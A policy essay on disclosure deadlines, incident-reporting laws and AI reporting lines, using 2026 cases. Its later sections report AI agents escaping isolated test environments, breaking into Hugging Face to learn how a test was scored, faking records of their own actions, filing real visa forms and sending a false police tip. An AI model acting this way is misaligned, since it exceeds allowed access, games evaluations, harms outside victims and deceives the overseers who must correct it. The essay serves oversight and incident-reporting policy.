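Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a fix takes 26 weeks without a deadline, about the six months that Google's researchers often saw. If attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw each week, they would hold it for an average of 5.8 weeks before the fix, counting zero for flaws they never find. If a deadline brings the fix forward to week 13, the average falls by 4.2 weeks, to 1.6. But vendors miss the deadline for about 4.5 percent of flaws. If each of those stays public and unfixed for four weeks, the deadline adds an average of 0.18 weeks of public exposure per flaw. On these assumptions, the deadline would do more harm than good only if a week of public exposure did more than 20 times the damage of a week in which attackers held the flaw secretly.

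The result is very different if vendors hardly respond. Bringing the fix forward from week 14 to week 13 saves only 0.24 weeks, and public exposure would need to be only about a third more damaging to cancel the benefit. The evidence on vendors' behaviour therefore matters a great deal. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), using a formal model in which a vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society, so a public body should shorten the period of secrecy to get the patch out sooner.

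### What AI does to the calculation

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, says that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. An attacker with a similar model can find many of the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that independent rediscovery is rising. Neither source gives a rate of rediscovery, and the table shows how much depends on that rate.

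| Weekly chance of rediscovery | After 30 days | After 45 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| 5% | 20% | 28% | 36% | 48% |
| 10% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 74% |

At 10 percent a week, attackers probably have the flaw well before day 90, and most of the secrecy protects nobody.

Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure deadlines in November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, with few exceptions. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for both. CERT/CC's policy says that going below 45 days would not realistically help, but Project Zero and Anthropic evidently no longer agree.

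Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold details after a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich dropped the extra 30-day wait because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Silvanovich's argument seems right for skilled attackers, but less capable ones may still benefit from a detailed write-up, so Anthropic's caution is defensible.

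They also differ on severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. Severity also makes little difference in the calculation above, because a worse flaw does more damage whether it is secret or public. But shorter deadlines for dangerous flaws give a vendor with many reports an order in which to work on them.

Short deadlines will be hard to meet even if models write the patches. In Schoen's data on open-source browsers from 2019 to 2021, a fix took about nine days to appear in the public code and another 37 to reach users. The total averaged 29.9 days for Chrome, 37.8 for Firefox and 72.7 for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, so only Chrome's average would meet a 30-day deadline. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden cut to its deadline could lead some of them to stop trying to meet it, and that minor flaws with a deadline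 could get fixed before serious ones without one. The team shortened its deadline in stages partly for these reasons.

Organisations that find flaws can also miss their own deadlines for publishing them. Anthropic admits that it breached its existing policy by leaving some serious flaws unpublished more than 90 days after reporting them, and it has given the maintainers another 30 days.

AI also makes early warnings riskier. In 2025 Project Zero thought that announcing a flaw in a named product would not give attackers useful information. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved. One case does not show how often this works, but an announcement that was harmless in 2025 may now need to be vaguer or come later.

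### Four laws on reporting attacks

The United States and the European Union each have two major laws that require companies to report cyberattacks or the flaws behind them. The laws differ in who must report, to whom, and when the deadline starts.

| | CIRCIA (US) | SEC rule (US) | NIS2 (EU) | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Critical infrastructure organisations | Public companies | Organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | Makers of hardware and software |
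| What they report | Substantial incidents and ransom payments | Incidents that matter to investors | Significant incidents | Flaws under active attack; severe incidents affecting a product's security |
| First deadline | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Four business days after deciding that it is material | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice |
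| Final report | Updates until the incident is over | Amended filing if facts were missing | Usually one month after the fuller notice | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw; one month after the fuller notice for an incident |
| Recipient | The cybersecurity agency CISA | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | National response team or regulator | National response team and the EU agency ENISA |
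| Status | Final rule pending in November 2026 | In force | In force through national laws | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but its reporting mandate is not yet in effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. New York copied CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline for AI incidents, and its version may take effect before CIRCIA's.

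The break-in involving Larch, the invented AI model, illustrates how these laws fit together. Suppose the hospital belongs to a listed American company that also runs hospitals in Europe, and the attack affects hospitals in both places. The company discovers it at nine on a Monday morning. Under NIS2 it owes a warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notice by nine on Thursday. CIRCIA, if its rule were in force, would also require a report by Thursday. If the company decides on Wednesday that the attack is material, its SEC filing is due the following Tuesday. If the criminal got in through a flaw in the hospital's software, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the software's maker to report the flaw within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting it. The criminal's use of Larch does not by itself make its developer subject to any of these deadlines.

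Of the four rules, only the SEC's makes the report public straight away, because it is meant to inform investors. Publicity can help an attacker who is still inside the network, so a company can delay its filing if the US attorney general finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to public safety or national security. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell authorities about flaws before a fix exists. While it was being drafted, security experts objected that a store of such reports would be a tempting target for hackers and intelligence agencies.

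### Duplicate reports, too many reports and liability

Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that contractors will also have to report breaches within 72 hours. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA into existing requirements. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the final text isn't public yet, so companies can't tell how well it fits those requirements.

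CIRCIA lets a company skip a report if it has already given another agency substantially the same information on a similar timetable and that agency has an agreement with CISA to share it. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by having manufacturers file once, through a single platform that passes the report to the national team and ENISA. A shared form with a few extra questions for each agency would remove most of the duplication. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would be harder, because an investor and a power-grid operator need to know about different events.

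Too many reports can be as unhelpful as too few. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* puts the number of organisations under the proposed CIRCIA rule at 316,244. If one in twenty reported one incident a year, CISA would receive about 43 reports a day. In November 2026 the agency introduced a more detailed form that describes attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK, partly to spot when separate incidents belong to the same campaign. Better forms help an agency sort its reports, but it still needs staff to act on them.

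Companies also worry that a report will be used against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to last ten years, protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats with the government or each other. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that the Act expired on 1 October 2025 and that Congress revived it in November, after a six-week lapse, but only until 30 January 2026. Such short-term protection is a poor basis for a company's long-term policy, because its lawyers have to check whether the law is in force before they approve sharing information.

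The reporting laws offer narrower protections. CIRCIA prevents anyone from suing a company merely because it submitted a report, and generally stops regulators from punishing the company based on the report alone. Under NIS2, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase liability. Neither law stops a customer whose data leaked from suing over the leak. This limit seems right, because reporting an attack should not excuse a company's careless security.

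### What carries over to AI

Project Zero's decision to publish without first agreeing with the vendor that a flaw is fixed would suit AI well. The team used to exchange several messages with a vendor over a single report to reach that agreement, but Silvanovich ended the practice as the number of reports grew. Agreeing that a jailbreak is fixed would be even harder, because a developer may block one wording while another still works.

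AI companies have been stricter with other firms than with themselves. Anthropic will soon give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw, yet the non-disclosure agreement in its programme for weapons jailbreaks has no end date. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, while Google DeepMind excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. There are good reasons to keep the details of a weapons jailbreak secret permanently, but those reasons don't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it.

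Fixes can reach users faster in AI than in most software because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for everyone without waiting for users to install anything. A 90-day maximum for publishing the details of a broken safeguard, borrowed from software practice, therefore looks too long, and 45 days seems more reasonable. Under a 45-day limit, the full report on Larch would come out by 3 August, before the September break-in, instead of 17 September. None of this helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

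AI developers can also measure the chance that a flaw will be rediscovered, which software vendors mostly have to guess. Once a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer can search its logs for other customers who used it before or after the report, at least for hosted models whose logs it keeps. If the developer found that criminals were already using the jailbreak, the deadline could drop to seven days, as it does at Anthropic for software flaws under active attack.

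The laws on attacks are a less complete model for AI because they mostly rely on a victim noticing damage to its own systems. The hospital knows that somebody stole its records but may not know that the thief used Larch. Larch's developer can see the conversation but may not know that the theft succeeded, so officials would need reports from both. When an agent tries a forbidden login inside the developer's own network and fails, there may be no victim. European law's two-step reporting, in which a short warning is followed later by an explanation, does carry over to AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) criticizes deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause, and two-step reporting avoids that problem.

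The Forum also warns that broad definitions would make serious incidents hard to spot among trivial ones. CISA may have this problem with hundreds of thousands of organisations, but an office receiving reports from a dozen or two frontier developers could read them all. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, which it has so far piloted only among its own members, so officials might never hear about the failed login.

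A better argument for a separate channel is that people report less when a fine may follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine industries and found that, for this reason, few reporting systems are designed both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. AI companies should have to report serious harm to a regulator that can fine them, but an engineer who notices a near miss will probably be more willing to report it to someone without that power.

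## How an AI incident reporting line works

People use the word "hotline" for at least four kinds of AI reporting line: a channel that developers must use by law, an open line for the public and for companies that an AI agent has harmed, a confidential line for employees, and a link between governments. Their callers and purposes differ, so a good design for one can easily be a bad design for another.

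### Four lines and who answers them

The reporting line for developers is the best established. California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office already take reports from developers. New York's new office, which *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls DIGIT, will start in January 2027. It's hard to say how much developers use these lines, because California doesn't have to publish figures until 2027, and New York doesn't have to until 2028.

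The public can report an incident in several places, but the people who receive these reports rarely have to act on them, and California's office does not have to review them. Volunteers run two general databases. One, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The other, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries that July. Both rely on media coverage, so they will probably miss an incident that no journalist heard about.

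Most people would not think to call a government office. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and 10 percent a government agency. A public line will therefore miss most complaints unless companies pass them on. China has required AI services to give users a complaints channel since 2023, but the services must report only illegal content to the government.

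Employees have some protected reporting channels. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, and the European AI Office opened an external one in November 2025 for suspected breaches of the AI Act. These are mainly for people who think their employer is breaking the law or creating a serious danger. An engineer at the developer of Larch, the invented model, might only want others to know that an agent had tried a forbidden login, without accusing anyone. NASA runs a confidential line for American pilots to report close calls, but AI engineers still seem to have nothing like it.

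The incident reporting line between governments is the least developed. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use almost the same words but do not define an incident. In September, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), described the channel as still a concept. The US Treasury Secretary led the American side, but China had not said who would answer the line on its side. The two countries also had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

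Huxiu connects the channel to an event that CNN had revealed a week earlier. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst rejected the report. Neither government has publicly linked the event to the channel, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a link. A hotline might not have helped before the boarding, since the officers in charge believed the report and had no reason to call. It would have been more useful afterwards, to explain that the boarding was a mistake and not the start of something larger. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, which seems right, because officials are unlikely to trust people they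 have never spoken to.

### What the American agencies mean by an incident

In October 2026, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had already asked NIST to work with industry on bringing AI into incident-response standards (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

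Under the practices, an agent's significant uninstructed actions count as a control incident even if they breached only implicit limits. A near miss must involve a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

Larch's failed login in May would probably be a control incident. If the company decided that a single failed attempt was not "significant", the login would still be a near miss. Either way, the practices would cover it, while the California and New York laws do not clearly do so. The NSA's own press release defines control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026), which would leave out the failed login. Companies should use the full definition, because they need to hear about attempts like this one, which failed only because a password had expired.

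The September break-in at the hospital would not be a control incident, because a criminal instructed Larch to do it. The agencies also treat an agent as "instructed" if an attacker hides commands in something it reads, such as a web page. The distinction is sensible for research but hard to make in the first hour, when the logs may show what the agent did but not why. A first report should therefore describe the action and leave the cause open.

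The definition also covers incidents outside computer security, such as an agent making payments without permission, contacting outsiders or moving machinery in unauthorised ways. The agencies advise companies to write their own criteria and severity scores before an incident happens, but they also say severity scores need more work. Until there is a common scale, companies may rate the same event differently.

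### The path of a report

An incident has to go through seven steps before other developers can learn from it: detection, a decision that it qualifies, a first notice, triage, a fuller report, an investigation, and feedback. Publication is the eighth step. If each of the first seven steps independently worked 90 percent of the time, other developers could learn from only 48 percent of incidents. If detection worked only half the time and the other six rates stayed the same, the share would fall to 27 percent.

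Detection may well be the weakest step. METR's president told Congress in October 2026 that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands more escapes from test environments might have happened that summer. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone and want companies to check that the monitors work. If a company doesn't notice an incident, none of the later steps can happen, and the company will look safer than a competitor that checks its logs carefully. Officials should therefore not take a low number of reports as a sign of safety.

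The company must then decide whether the event qualifies, and vague rules make it easy to decide that it does not. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that denied their defects were related to safety, one of which later recalled cars for the same defects. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent. For AI, officials could require a company to keep a short written record whenever it reviews an incident and decides not to report it. They could then inspect a sample of those decisions without receiving a report of every minor event.

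A company's first notice only has to include what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger is continuing. If it arrives late, officials can't warn other companies in time. Although the ten practices list reporting after recovery, companies should not wait for recovery before they report, because it can take weeks to be sure that an agent is fully contained.

Triage means deciding who needs to act and how soon. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a good model. It takes calls about many kinds of accident and passes reports of oil spills to the environmental agency and train crashes to the railway regulator, so callers do not need to know which office is responsible. Incident reporting in American cybersecurity works less well. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies. A report that goes to the wrong office may sit unread while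 the AI agent involved is still running.

The fuller report depends on evidence, so the practices include collecting, retaining and analysing it. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, so engineers may not be able to reproduce an incident by repeating the task. They need the original logs, the exact version of the model and a record of the tools it could use. But companies that fear a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, a problem that has weakened incident reporting in other fields. A duty to keep evidence should therefore apply to routine logs, even before anyone has recognised an incident.

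Without a proper investigation, Larch's developer might delete the expired password but leave its agents free to search shared folders for others. Asking the model what happened may not help much. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate major incidents and recommend changes. Such an agency would probably find it easier than the developer to conclude that the whole system of permissions was badly designed.

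If a company keeps the lesson from an incident to itself, others may repeat the mistake. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no examples. Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed the White House accord, are not among the six companies in the pilot.

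If the reporting line publishes nothing, researchers cannot look for patterns across companies, and a business choosing an AI agent cannot learn how similar agents have failed. A short public account of each incident, with names and dangerous details removed, would be enough for most of these readers.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. In Larch's case, response would mean cutting off the agent's access, reporting would mean telling an official if the event qualified, and sharing would mean warning other developers that agents may look for passwords in shared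 folders.

This distinction is useful because a rule that suits one activity can hinder another. Engineers should not have to finish a legal analysis before stopping an agent, and a company should not take on a new reporting duty by joining a discussion of early warning signs. The Forum also fairly points out that requiring companies to report does not give the government any ability to respond.

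However, the Forum treats reporting as information that flows mainly from companies to officials. If officials send nothing back, learning from incidents will depend on a group of companies that chooses its own members. Companies may also decline to take part, or drop out. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined the industry's voluntary system for reporting close calls, and some later left because they thought it achieved too little. An office that receives AI reports should have to send out lessons regularly, partly because people who see results have more reason to keep reporting.

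### Seven choices in designing a line

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions, drawing on nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They do not recommend a single design for AI. The last two columns of the table show one set of choices that would fit their evidence.

| Dimension | Options | Line for severe incidents | Line for near misses |
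|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Accountability | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, staff, users, victims, outside groups, governments | Developer to regulator | Staff to a body that cannot fine anyone |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Serious harm or loss of control | Everything short of that |
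| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Regulator knows the company | Only the receiving body knows the reporter |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Audit, possible penalties, publication | Lessons shared without names |

Larch illustrates the fourth dimension. The password in the shared folder was a hazard. It became a situation when the company gave an agent access to the folder, and a near miss when the login failed. If the login had worked and the agent had damaged something, that would have been harm. A reporting line that covers only harm gives the company no reason to report the first three stages.

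The case studies also support accepting reports from several kinds of sources. American aviation officials learn of about 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the total and add details to another 7 percent. With AI, the developer, the business using the agent and the victim may each see a different part of an incident, so duplicate reports could add useful details.

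Fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons people do not report incidents, and some remain afraid even when a system is anonymous. Anonymity is hard to arrange at an AI company, where only three or four people may have seen a particular log, so removing the engineer's name would not hide who sent the report. Complete anonymity also prevents follow-up questions. A confidential line, on which the receiving body knows the engineer's name but may not pass it on, is probably better for near misses. That body should be able to hold back a report until the details no longer identify one person.

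### Why severe and minor incidents need different channels

A mandatory line is meant to ensure that officials hear about the worst events even when the company would rather not report them. About 90 percent of reports to MedWatch, the American system for drugs and medical devices, come from manufacturers that have to send them. There is some evidence that reporting duties also change behaviour. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent, perhaps because companies became more careful.

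Severe events are too rare to learn much from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused no harm. A reporting line limited to major harm would have missed almost all of them. Requiring reports of every near miss would not easily solve this, because a rule cannot make an engineer disclose what nobody else knows. Legal protection for reports may work better. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though survey answers do not always predict behavior.

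Dixon and Frase propose combining three channels: mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by organisations and individuals, and a simple form for the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each would fill gaps in the others. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed many incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, while the public databases depended on what the press noticed. A central authority would set a minimum list of facts for every report, and each agency could add questions. Without a shared list, the two volunteer databases classify harm so differently that their records are hard to combine.

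The proposal came out in March 2024, before any American state had a reporting law for frontier AI, and it is still a good basic plan. But it needs a clear rule for events that belong in more than one channel. If a confidential report excuses the company from its legal duty, the company will report its worst incidents through the confidential channel. A voluntary report should protect the person who made it, but the company should still have to report a severe incident separately and could be penalized if it does not.

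The choice of host also matters. NIST seems a natural host for a confidential near-miss line because it writes standards and does not punish companies. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which could fine developers and order them to suspend models if the FRONTIER Act passed, so engineers might reasonably wonder who else in the department would see their reports. A neutral host is not enough to get companies to join, since NASA also runs the railway system that so few joined.

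### Models and agents outside the frontier

Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting lines for frontier developers will miss much of the danger. A compute threshold selects companies by how much compute they used to train a model, but the harm an agent can do depends on how much it does without supervision, where people use it and what tools it has. A fairly weak model that can make payments for a bank may be more dangerous than a stronger one in a chat window. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to work in unconstrained environments.

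An incident reporting line can miss misuse of open-weight models. The original developer usually cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers, and criminals would not report their own attacks. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running locally could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

These are strong arguments for collecting reports from more people, but weaker ones for giving everyone the same duties. Officials can read everything the few frontier developers send. If every business with an AI agent had to report every near miss, however, a small office could receive thousands of reports about errors such as incorrect invoices.

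It would be better to require frontier developers to report both severe incidents and serious control incidents, and to require businesses that use AI to report only severe harm. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, and pesticide reporting offers a precedent. Pesticide makers cannot see what happens on every farm, so information also comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories. Many of the reporting lines needed for AI already exist. Hospitals, utilities and other organisations report attacks to cybersecurity agencies, which could also ask whether an AI agent seemed to be involved. The victim of a worm often would not know, but a specialist comparing twenty reports might be able to tell.

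## What the incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

In 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted on outside organisations' systems without anyone telling them to, and in several cases broke into them. Fischer and Presta conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no such event has clearly met the threshold for a mandatory report in California, New York or Illinois. The public has learned about these events mostly from companies that chose to disclose them, and sometimes from journalists.

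### Five incidents and their dates

In June an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September, a month after OpenAI did. OpenAI gave notice by emailing a general public inbox. It has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

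Hoefer describes two stranger episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

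| Incident | Happened | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | About August | September | By 23 September |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By November, nearly two months late |
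| Anthropic model files visa forms | May and August | By early October | By early October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

Much of the delay in reporting came before developers noticed the incidents. Anthropic took about two months to find the police tip, then told the police within a couple of weeks. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face break-in and one more to tell Hugging Face. State reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a shorter deadline would have changed little in either case. A shorter deadline could have mattered in the Medicare incident, where OpenAI said nothing for a month, twice California's 15-day deadline and ten times New York's 72-hour deadline.

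The Gemini case also raises the question of who should report. The laboratory running the test may have been better placed than Google to see the break-ins, but the state laws require only the developer to report.

The five incidents in the table are all ones that somebody noticed and made public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that people learned of the recent cases from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, not from any reporting regime. So the table can't show how often agents break out. It also can't show whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than Google's, because one company may search its logs more carefully than the other. The table probably understates detection delays too, since an August incident that takes six months to find would not be in it yet. But even a few cases show that a leading developer can go weeks without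 noticing what its agents have done to somebody else.

### Hugging Face, from the first warning to the full report

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its case is the best documented because the victim, the developer and an outside team each published an account.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and kept the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it show that the company had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside shared software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security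 evaluation and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared software had failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or its significance. Other staff had seen it in May and June, so the company's internal reporting had failed before the question of telling outsiders arose. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

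Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's dates fit that account. An alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen login details, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them.

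OpenAI (2026) told the public about the incident on 21 July and called its findings preliminary. Three days later, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's CSET, was among those asking for far more detail (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then published a 23-page account (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post, one of which disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first post. That is quick for an investigation of this size, and the report includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision to let the June run continue.

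If the 27 June alert had started a reporting deadline, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents reached Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day rule, the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. An earlier report might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's own responders had the same facts and let the run continue. But somebody would have had to write down that isolated agents were communicating with each other, and the people who restarted the evaluations on 7 July might then have read it.

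### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

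The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the models were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check their method. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A company that accepted the July explanation might only have hidden the answers better. The later explanation is a reason to also remove impossible tasks, or to give agents an acceptable way to give up.

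OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation. These did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's response and repairs were adequate. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not query the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

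Some of the evidence was unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The fakes the team found were small experiments, but the team could not rule out that it had missed better ones. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them.

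OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they flag, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but that pressure is a good reason not to let a company decide whether it will be investigated. METR has called for fuller inquiries that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

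### Why California did not count it

California officials said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories are easy to rule out because they require injury, death or catastrophic damage, though one of them, loss of control, is otherwise a fair description of what happened.

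The remaining category, deception, has three conditions, which Arnold and Llerena worked through in July, before the detailed reports came out. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything, but the August finding that agents faked parts of their own records makes this condition much easier to meet. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, which was probably the case because OpenAI was testing hacking skills, not honesty.

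The last condition is that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy because the event caused limited financial harm and no injuries. California's answer is easiest to defend here. Still, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed. A less cautious official could have quoted that statement and found the condition met.

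State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the state made a mistake in choosing it over his earlier, broader bill. But officials would not have learned much from a wider definition of an incident alone, because SB 53 requires a report to include little more than a date and a short statement of what happened. Arnold and Llerena list details they would have wanted, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it warned the victim, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI gave all three in August, but SB 53 would have allowed it to leave them out of a report.

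### The European dispute

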